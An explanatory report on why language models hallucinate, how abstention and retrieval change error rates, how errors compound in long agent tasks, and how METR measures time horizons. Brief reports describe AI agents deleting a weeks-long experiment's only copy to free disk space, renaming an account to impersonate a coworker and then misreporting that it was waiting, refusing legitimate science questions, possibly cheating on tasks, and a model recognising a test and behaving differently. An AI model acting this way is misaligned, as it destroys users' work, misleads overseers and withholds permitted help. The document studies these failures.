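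The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic. A model can work out that 17 + 38 = 55 even if it never saw that statement in training. The result therefore applies only to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays.

The once-seen bound has similar limits. Real facts are seldom completely random, and the bound is too pessimistic for those that aren't. A model that has seen many shops' policies will guess 30 days more often than 43, and will sometimes be right. Other simplifications make the bound too optimistic. Real training text contains errors, and there is usually more than one way to state a fact. Kalai and colleagues expect both to cause more hallucinations. The theory also assumes that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training data, but a shop's customers ask mostly about that shop, whose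 policy may barely appear in the data.

The theorems explain why language models tend to invent facts, but they do not predict the error rate of a finished assistant. Later training could teach a model to abstain, though developers often score models in ways that reward guessing.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Mohsin and colleagues argue that no model can be free of hallucination, whatever its size, design or training. Their main argument uses diagonalization, a proof method that Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli had already applied to language models in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024).

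The proof lists all models in order (model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on) and all questions in the same way. It then defines the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, and so on down the list. Every model is now wrong about at least one question. A stronger version makes the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all the models up to that number. Model 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every question after it, which is infinitely many. (Mohsin and colleagues restate this stronger result, but a slip in their formula contradicts each model only once. The proof by Xu and colleagues works.)

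The mathematics is sound, but the proof constructs its "correct answers" to contradict the models. It shows that some possible set of truths would defeat any given list of models, but not that birthdays or returns policies are such a set. Xu and colleagues also accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem about all computable models does not apply to a system that can draw on outside knowledge.

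Some real problems are unsolvable by any program. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Mohsin and colleagues use this to show that a model which must answer yes or no to all such questions gives infinitely many wrong answers. If it gave only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would produce the program that Turing proved impossible. But this proof, too, assumes that the model cannot say "I don't know".

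A model can have infinitely many questions it gets wrong and still err very rarely. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question from 21 onward errs, on average, less than once in a million uses. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that enough good training data can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, even where the diagonal proof applies. They do not show that anyone could collect that much data, and the amount could be enormous because their proof does not assume that the truth follows any pattern.

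Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that hallucination is inevitable, replying that models "can abstain when uncertain". Three of the four have worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer. Their preprint describes a system that cannot hallucinate because it answers only with a calculator and a database of fixed questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. The example disproves the claim that every language model must hallucinate. But such a system can answer very little, so the example does not show that a general assistant could avoid hallucination and remain useful.

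The two sides are therefore mostly proving different things, and both can be right. Mohsin and colleagues show that no model can answer every possible question correctly, and Kalai and colleagues show that a model which may decline some questions need not state falsehoods. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, connects these results by asking how many questions a system can answer if it must never be wrong. In formal arithmetic, for example, a program that is never wrong must abstain on some statements that can be proved or disproved. Imamura notes that worst-case results like this do not estimate how often deployed models hallucinate.

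Abstaining at the right moments is also hard in practice, because a model must recognise what it knows. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a model that has seen every relevant fact, without errors, and may reject any claim it does not recognise. Its only limitation is the memory it has for distinguishing a small number of facts from a vast number of plausible claims. Under the scoring that pretraining uses, the best use of limited memory is to give all the facts and some falsehoods equally high confidence. In experiments, small models trained on random strings and larger models further trained on book identification numbers behaved this way.

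A model that must accept every fact as true needs log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact, where ε is the share of falsehoods it also accepts. With ten bits per fact, ε is about one in a thousand. If there are a thousand plausible falsehoods for every fact, the model still accepts about as many falsehoods as facts. Each time ε is halved, the model needs one more bit per fact.

With the same memory, the model can accept fewer falsehoods if it also rejects some facts it has seen. A shop assistant tuned this way would invent fewer policies but also say "I don't know" to some customers whose questions it could have answered. Guo and Li point out that looking facts up in an outside source removes this memory limit.

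## Abstention and retrieval: why hallucination persists and how far it has fallen

A developer who wants an assistant to make things up less often has to decide how unsure it should be before it says "I don't know". Most tests of language models reward guessing instead, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

### Why guessing wins

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model scores higher on average by answering, however small its chance of being right. A model that guessed 1,000 unknown birthdays would gain almost three points on average and state about 997 falsehoods.

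Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, but o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% and GPT-5-mini on only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined most of them. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to guess, its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, so declining those questions was reasonable.

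They also examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench may score a guess above an admission of uncertainty, because its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some factual errors or hallucinations.

Developers use such scores to choose training data, algorithms and models, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this causes hallucination to persist. Their argument is plausible, but they did not measure how developers respond to the scores. Scores also can't be the whole explanation, because developers faced the same benchmarks in 2025 and their models still differed greatly in how often they guessed.

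### When an answer is worth the risk

A penalty for errors changes the best policy. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average, while abstaining still earns zero. Answering is better when p is greater than L(1 − p), which rearranges to:

p > L/(1 + L)

The table applies this to an answer that is 80% likely to be right.

| Penalty L | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
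|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm the error does. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up meaning for an acronym with a made-up weight limit for a lift. A shop's AI assistant might reasonably guess which of two lamps looks better in a small room, but it should need more confidence to state a refund deadline.

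The rule also requires a model to estimate accurately how likely it is to be right. If a model is 90% confident in answers that are right only 70% of the time, it will answer when the penalty for an error is 3 points and lose an average of 0.2 points per question. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that makes only false statements, each with 0% confidence, is perfectly calibrated but still misleads a customer who overlooks the confidence level.

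Examiners have long deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, an approach they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise.

### Two answers to 4,326 questions

A February 2026 study tested a simple remedy for hallucination on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using every SimpleQA question, and compared the results with each model's ordinary answers. Under the remedy, the model answers each question twice, independently, and then receives both answers and judges whether they agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know".

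In one set of runs, the questions mentioned no scoring rule. The error rates below follow from the difference between each model's score with no penalty and its score with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Right, ordinary answers | Right, with the check | Wrong, ordinary answers | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
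| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer choosing by accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, the check improves all four scores.

The check catches an error only if the model's answer changes. About 13% of the answers Gemini 3 Pro still gave after the check were wrong, compared with 37% for Claude Opus 4.5.

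In the other runs, each question included the credit for abstaining, in amounts equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Stating this credit helped even without the check. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Adding the check raised the scores of all four models at every penalty.

When there is no penalty for wrong answers, abstaining is pointless, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. This raised accuracy by one or two points. The gain came from the second attempt and is not evidence for or against abstention, but it does mean that a developer could adopt the two-answer method without losing accuracy.

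The models also adjusted too little to the penalties. Even though the question stated the rule, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers. A shop could put that requirement in its assistant's instructions, but judging by these scores, the four models would probably have followed it only in part.

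### Reading a hallucination rate

Newer models have a larger test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Its 6,000 difficult questions cover 42 topics, including law, health, business and software, and test what a model learned in training. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1.

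The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partly right answers and abstentions:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

A rate of 60% means that, when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 60% of the time, not that 60% of its answers were false.

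Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard from around 1 November 2026 shows how much the measures can differ. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answered about 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 32% of questions it did not get right, was therefore about 22/32 = 69%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If its accuracy is A%, its share of wrong answers is 0.11 × (100 − A)%, and A minus that share is 54. This makes its accuracy about 59% and its share of wrong answers about 5%. The model gave fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 but less than a quarter as many wrong ones.

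Which model is better depends on the penalty. These are their approximate scores per 100 questions, assuming that neither model changes its behaviour:

| Penalty L | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 |

The two models tie at a penalty of about 0.54, where an error does about 0.54 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If errors do more harm than that, Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice.

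### How far the errors have fallen

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis found that all but three of the models it tested gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best net score was barely above zero. The top score on its board reached 33 in April 2026, 44 in September and 54 by about the start of November.

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. These changes do not explain the rise, because models scored two points lower on average on the new set.

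Part of the improvement comes from models' greater knowledge. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in April, at 57%, and a net score of 20, so it was wrong on about 37% of questions. Its hallucination rate was about 86%. Fable 5.1 later raised accuracy by 11 percentage points and cut wrong answers by 15, but when it didn't answer correctly, it still usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

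The other part comes from abstaining more, and developers differ in how far their models have improved at this. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at just under 30%, and the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were more than three times as high. A year later Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%. OpenAI's newest models have improved much less by this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting.

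GPT-6.2 Astra is also one of the most knowledgeable models, second in accuracy only to Claude Fable 5.2. If its accuracy were the same as Fable 5.1's, 68%, about 19% of its responses would be wrong, and fewer if its accuracy were higher. These figures come from difficult questions, so they overstate how often the models get everyday facts wrong. But they show that a leading model of late 2026 can still guess more often than it abstains when it doesn't know the answer.

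Scoring has begun to change too. In its main index of model ability, Artificial Analysis now gives a 5% weight to avoiding hallucination and 10% to accuracy on the same questions. If the hallucination score is 100% minus the hallucination rate, Gemini 4 Carbon earns about 10.3 of those 15 points and Fable 5.1 about 8.4, so a model can gain on this part of the index by declining to answer. Another of its indexes includes multiple-choice questions with an option to decline.

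### What retrieval repairs

Retrieval means fetching documents and giving them to the model to answer from, so a shop's assistant doesn't need to have memorised the returns policy. Typically, software divides the shop's documents into passages, searches for those that best match the customer's question and adds them to the model's context. The model then writes an answer, often citing the passages it used.

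Retrieval supplies the arbitrary facts that training teaches badly, and it replaces outdated ones, provided that somebody keeps the documents current.

Retrieval helps only if the system searches. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular assistants what PGGB stands for. None searched the web, and each gave a different wrong answer, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Retrieval also can't supply facts that are not in any document a search could reach, such as a private person's birthday.

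### Wrong and missing documents

The search can return the wrong document. A shop may keep last year's policy in the same folder as this year's, or have separate rules for its stores and its website. An assistant that accurately repeats the wrong one gives a wrong answer with a real citation.

A model may also need some knowledge of a subject to search for it well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a programmer asking about MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that interprets MCP as "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing, however good the available documents are.

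Missing information is harder to notice. The shop's returns policy has no rule on opened headphones, but a search for one still fills the context with other text about returns. A model can then easily make up a restocking fee.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten small open models on three datasets of such questions. In one, each question comes with a passage that seems to answer it but doesn't. In another, the questions require several documents, one of which is missing. The third has open questions with no definite answer. The researchers took the model's token scores from just before each response began, and compared the highest score for a token that would start an answer with the highest score for one that would start an abstention.

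On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. This leaning matched what the models then wrote in about 98% of cases. All ten models have between 3 and 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights), so the rates may not apply to the largest models. They are relevant to a company that runs a small model on its own computers to save money or protect its data.

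The models could partly distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Given one of each, a model leaned more strongly towards answering the answerable one about 81% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues traced the errors to a small set of components. Those in earlier layers make the model more likely to answer, and those in later layers make it less likely, but often by too little to change the outcome.

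### Answers that depart from the source

Even with the right document in its context, a model can misread a table, leave out an exception or add a detail from its training data. For example, if a store's policy says that returns are free within 30 days, except for furniture, an assistant might leave out the exception and wrongly tell a customer that she can return her sofa for free.

Omissions like this one are easy to miss because every sentence in the answer may be supported. They can also get worse from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a question-answering test for coding agents, where it was more likely to omit key facts.

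Long professional documents remain difficult for models. GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, gives models such documents and checks each response against a detailed list of criteria. In October 2026, the best model that Artificial Analysis tested met every criterion on only 33% of tasks. A response can fail because it hallucinates, reasons badly or leaves something out, so the 67% failure rate is not a hallucination rate. But a company that needs a complete and correct answer from a long document would still have to check the response, even though the model was given the document.

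A citation can fail because the cited document doesn't exist, as with the invented cases that lawyers have put in court filings. In a system with a fixed library, ordinary code can prevent this by rejecting any citation that isn't in the library. That check doesn't show whether a real document supports the claim. The passage may be about something else, support only half of the sentence, or state a rule that a later passage overrides. Somebody has to compare the claim with the passage, and readers may be less inclined to do so when they see a citation.

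Legal work shows why this check should be separate from a check for completeness. Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark, built with the legal AI company Harvey, that has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. A panel of three judges grades each piece of work against a list of criteria, and the current version of the benchmark also compares the work with the source documents. Work that meets every criterion still receives no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This is a sensible standard for a legal memo because one invented clause can undo an otherwise thorough analysis.

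Another benchmark on Artificial Analysis' list uses long, fragmented medical records of the kind that insurance reviewers read, and the model has to combine information from several documents. The model can cite one page accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion if another page records that the doctor later changed the diagnosis.

Kalai and colleagues point out that language models used as graders sometimes mark long, wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. A test graded this way can therefore reward the hallucinations it is meant to discourage.

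### The cost of declining

A model can have a very low hallucination rate and still be of little use. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's September leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with little factual knowledge.

A more serious example is Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which had the lowest rate on the November board, 4%. Its net score was not among the top three, so it was at most 46, which limits its accuracy to about 48%. It answered only about 2% of the questions wrongly, but it gave neither a correct nor an incorrect answer to at least half of them. A shop whose staff can take over difficult questions might like that balance, but a customer who writes when no staff are available might prefer a model that tries more often.

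Refusals for other reasons show how much declining to answer can reduce a model's usefulness in a particular field. Anthropic's safety rules led Claude Fable 5 to refuse some scientific questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Vals AI counted those refusals as failures, the model's overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th. An average over all users can therefore hide the fact that a product is nearly useless to some of them. The higher scores came from passing refused questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which shows that a refusal does much less harm when another system can take over.

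Making a model more cautious is also harder than it sounds. When Nguyen and colleagues made the components that promote answering ten times stronger, unnecessary abstentions almost disappeared. Making the components that promote abstention even 1,000 times stronger had little effect on unsupported answers. They had more success with a small separate program, trained on the activity of both sets of components, that decided whether the model should answer. It made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own inclination did, and cut unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5. So at least in small models, developers can avoid some of the refusals that annoy customers without causing more invented answers.

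## Compounding errors in tasks of many steps

An assistant that answers one question has one chance to be wrong. An agent that works through a long task makes dozens or hundreds of decisions, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. A simple argument turns this worry into a formula. It has four premises:

- Every step has the same chance, p, of going right.
- A failure at one step does not change the chance of failure at any other.
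- The agent never repairs an error.
- Any error ruins the whole task.

If every step of a task must succeed, and each does so independently with probability p, the chance of completing n steps is p^n. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

| Chance of getting one step right | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% | Steps until success falls to 90% |
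|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Even a small error rate at each step makes a long task likely to fail. If an agent completes each step correctly 99% of the time, a business that wants 90% of its tasks to succeed can trust it only with tasks of about ten steps or fewer.

The same arithmetic also has an optimistic reading, which comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They solve the formula for the number of steps, H, at which success falls to a chosen rate s:

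H = ln(s) / ln(p)

When p is close to 1, H is roughly ln(1/s) divided by the per-step error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles H. An improvement in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it raises the length of task a model has a 50% chance of completing from 69 steps to 138. Short tests can therefore understate progress on longer tasks.

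### A test of execution alone

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether models' accuracy stays constant over many steps. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the plan (which word comes next) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so the model only had to carry out the steps.

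The first models tested had 4 to 32 billion parameters and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption that p is constant.

The conversation grows with every turn, so its length alone might explain the decline. The researchers tested this by rewriting the model's earlier answers, changing how many were wrong while keeping the format the same. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length explains part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the number of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion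 parameters handled a correct history of 100 turns almost perfectly, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

The effect fits the way pretraining works, since a page of wrong sums plausibly continues with another wrong sum.

With reasoning switched on, however, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible causes: reinforcement learning rewards correct answers over likely continuations, and the software drops the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh. Models without reasoning also improved when the researchers removed old turns from the context, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

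Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one reply. The researchers measured the largest number of words whose values each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed at most six. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If p^n held, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

The experiment tested models from 2025 on addition, which a sensible developer would leave to ordinary code. It shows that a model can have the right method and still fail to carry it out correctly many times in a row, but it doesn't measure the error rate of an agent with tools. It also counts a run as failed from the first mistake, even if the model later corrects the total.

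### Errors cluster

Evidence from more realistic tasks also contradicts the premise of independence. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software repair, computer use through a text terminal, and biological data analysis. They counted a step as an error only if the agent made a decision that changed something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and led away from a solution.

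In software repair, 3.0% of steps were wrong when the previous step was right, compared with 40.4% when it was wrong. In the terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

When errors cluster, more runs are free of them than p^n predicts. The two rates for software repair make about 4.8% of steps wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, about 25% of 28-step runs (the average length for these tasks) would contain none. The share is closer to 43%, because an agent that has made no mistake yet has only a 3.0% chance of making one at the next step. The remaining runs each contain more errors than they would under independence, and are probably harder to save.

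The figures do not prove that one error causes the next. Errors would also cluster if some tasks were hard throughout or some agents were weak. The rewritten histories are better evidence of cause because the researchers changed only the errors. But reasoning models resisted that effect, so it may not explain the clusters in current agents. An agent's mistakes can also spread outside its context. If it deletes a file, every later step has to work without it, however clearly the model reasons.

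Failures also cluster by task, as Li and colleagues found when they ran each business task twenty times.

### Some errors get repaired

If an agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm, the rate of lasting errors per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent that is 99% accurate and repairs half of its errors completes a 100-step task 61% of the time. If it repairs nine in ten, it succeeds 90% of the time, as often as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. Success is similarly sensitive to recovery in a more detailed model from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), where raising the recovery rate from 0 to 0.25 lifts the share of runs that survive 100 steps from about 0.1 to 0.6.

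Real agents repair some of their errors, but far from all. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs where they made a mistake, and never detected the mistake in 38.5%. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, did worse. *ReflectPO* (2026) used another model to judge each of its steps on two benchmarks of conversations with tool use, and found errors in 79% to 96% of runs, depending on the benchmark. Qwen3-8B later recovered from about 19% of its wrong steps and corrected every error in only 14% of the runs that contained any.

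Whether errors compound depends largely on whether the agent gets feedback about its mistakes. Rahman and colleagues report that agents that repair software often overlook their errors but recover anyway, because the environment gives them plenty of feedback. Agents that work in a terminal notice their errors more often but, with less feedback, stay stuck.

*ASIWorld* (2026), which places agents in a survival game, found a similar pattern. Most agents eventually got past explicit errors, though often after a lot of trial and error. They did worse when nothing prompted them. One building project needs 37 structural pieces, which take hundreds of trips to gather and carry materials. A progress counter seemed to keep agents on track through the repetitive part, but they tended to forget the finishing steps that had no counter.

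Agents may not correct a mistake even when they have clear evidence of it. Wang and colleagues had a Claude model read the full record of 95 failed runs by teams of agents and trace each failure to its origin. The original mistake came at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those, or about 60 runs, no agent acted on it.

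Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Because Wang and colleagues studied only failures, their results can't show how often agents recover from a mistake and succeed. An early median position for the first error is also weak evidence against a constant error rate, because when errors are frequent, the first one will usually come early whether or not the rate changes.

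### Steps that matter and steps that don't

The agent that waited for Alex Turner took 98 actions, but only two of them, renaming the account and sending the message to the wrong person, changed anything outside its own context. Many steps in a long task can go wrong harmlessly. If a refund assistant looks up the wrong order and then the right one, the customer loses a few seconds. In a 100-step task where only 20 steps can do lasting damage, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds 82% of the time, rather than the 37% expected if an error at any step made the task fail.

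Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Long runs therefore fail more often partly because earlier failures lengthened them, so estimating a per-step error rate from the length of failed runs confuses cause and effect.

Whether an error ruins a task also depends on how the result is judged. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space while building some software, so it deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The benchmark recorded the task as solved because it checked only the software.

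### A year with a vending machine

If small errors are often harmless and serious ones lead to more errors, long runs should mostly go well or fail completely. The best-known example is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which puts agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders goods from suppliers by email, sets prices and keeps the machine stocked. Every decision is easy, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens. Each model had five runs.

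OpenAI's o3-mini increased its net worth in four of the five runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three. Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for a person who played once. But in its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing and ended with $476. Weaker models failed more often. Gemini 1.5 Flash did well in one run but broke down within days in the other four.

Most of the collapses began when the agent assumed, on the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, that the goods had already arrived, although they could come later in the day. Its attempt to restock the machine then failed. Waiting would have solved the problem, but Sonnet declared the business closed, treated the daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. In its worst run, o3-mini typed tool calls as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none of the calls ran.

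Agents rarely recovered from these states. In one exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that its business had failed, but more than 800 messages later it detected that its goods had been delivered and resumed selling.

Under p^n, an agent with 99.9% accuracy per message would get through 2,000 messages only 14% of the time. The successful agents did much better than that without being especially careful. In its most profitable run, Sonnet kept ordering new stock when it already had goods in storage. That run survived such mistakes for months, but a single wrong belief about a delivery ended another run.

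A full context does not explain the collapses. Sonnet's sales stopped, on average, 51 days after its context had filled, and across the models the two dates were hardly correlated. Still, five runs per model are too few to show how common collapse was, or whether runs fall into two separate groups.

The latest results look quite different. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version from Andon Labs, the company that Backlund and Petersson founded, the best models use their tools at a steady rate for a simulated year, with no sign of getting worse. The year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and suppliers may cheat, deliveries may come late and customers may demand refunds, though the agent also has better tools for notes and reminders.

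GPT-6 Astra leads the September 2026 table, with an average final balance of $15,515, plus or minus $1,074, over five runs. A single run ending near zero would have made the spread more than twice as large. Grok models have improved especially fast. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports an average of $10,537 for Grok 4.7, compared with $35 for Grok 4.3, which had lost most of its starting money.

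The best agents still earn much less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. Since Astra's runs don't seem to break down, most of the gap must come from ordinary business decisions, such as which supplier to use and how hard to bargain.

A newer and generally very capable model, Claude Fable 5.2, did worse for a reason that has little to do with accumulating slips. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that it came only twelfth. The model recognised the test and even recalled details from the original paper. It suspected that its suppliers were fake and that customer complaints were test questions, and it placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices. It was partly right, since the whole business was a simulation, but this one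 suspicion affected its decisions all year, so its errors were far from independent.

### A baseline for long tasks

Researchers who study long tasks now treat p^n with caution. Wang and colleagues call it only a baseline. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes independent compounding as a useful starting assumption that nobody has confirmed as a law. It also considers the alternative seen in the first vending machines, where a run either goes well or fails catastrophically, and researchers can't yet predict what will trigger a failure.

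The formula could account for repair and harmless steps if p were redefined as the chance that a step causes no fatal, unrepaired error. A constant risk of such an error could fit some tasks quite well, and the half-life model makes a similar assumption about working time. But testers can't measure this p one step at a time, because whether an error is fatal depends on what happens afterwards. They have to watch whole runs, which already show how often the agent succeeds.

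The original formula works best for jobs that meet its assumptions, such as copying 100 unrelated amounts into accounts that nobody will check. At 99% accuracy per entry, that job has about a 63% chance of at least one wrong entry. The formula applies less well when a longer job is split into steps that software can check, because the agent then has a chance to repair each error.

For other work, p^n is most useful as a baseline. If an agent completes more long tasks than p^n predicts, it may be correcting its errors, or its errors may be clustered or harmless. If it completes fewer, its accuracy is probably falling as the task goes on, and the developer should look at what is building up in its context. When many failures share one trigger, removing the trigger might prevent more of them than a better model would. In the first vending-machine runs, a clearer delivery email might have done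 this.

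## How long a task a model can complete, and at what success rate

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure with a success rate of 50%, and METR also publishes horizons at 80%.

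### From stopwatch to curve

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check each result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
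2. An agent attempts each task six times. Code marks every attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look at attempts in which the agent may have cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

The curve is logistic, which means that it falls from nearly 1 for very short tasks to nearly 0 for very long ones. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) simplifies to:

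p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the agent's actual passes and fails most likely. Solving for t gives the horizon H at any success rate s:

H = h × (1/s − 1)^(1/β)

According to METR, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had time horizons of 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These figures make β about 0.8, which means the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. On this curve, GPT-5 would complete about a fifth of the tasks that take a person twelve and a half hours.

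### A measure of difficulty

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often take it to mean that the agent can work alone for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

A model doesn't have a longer time horizon just because it can run for a long time. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

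A model can consistently succeed on some tasks at its 50% horizon and consistently fail on others of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Other researchers who ran business tasks twenty times also found that failures were partly concentrated on particular tasks.

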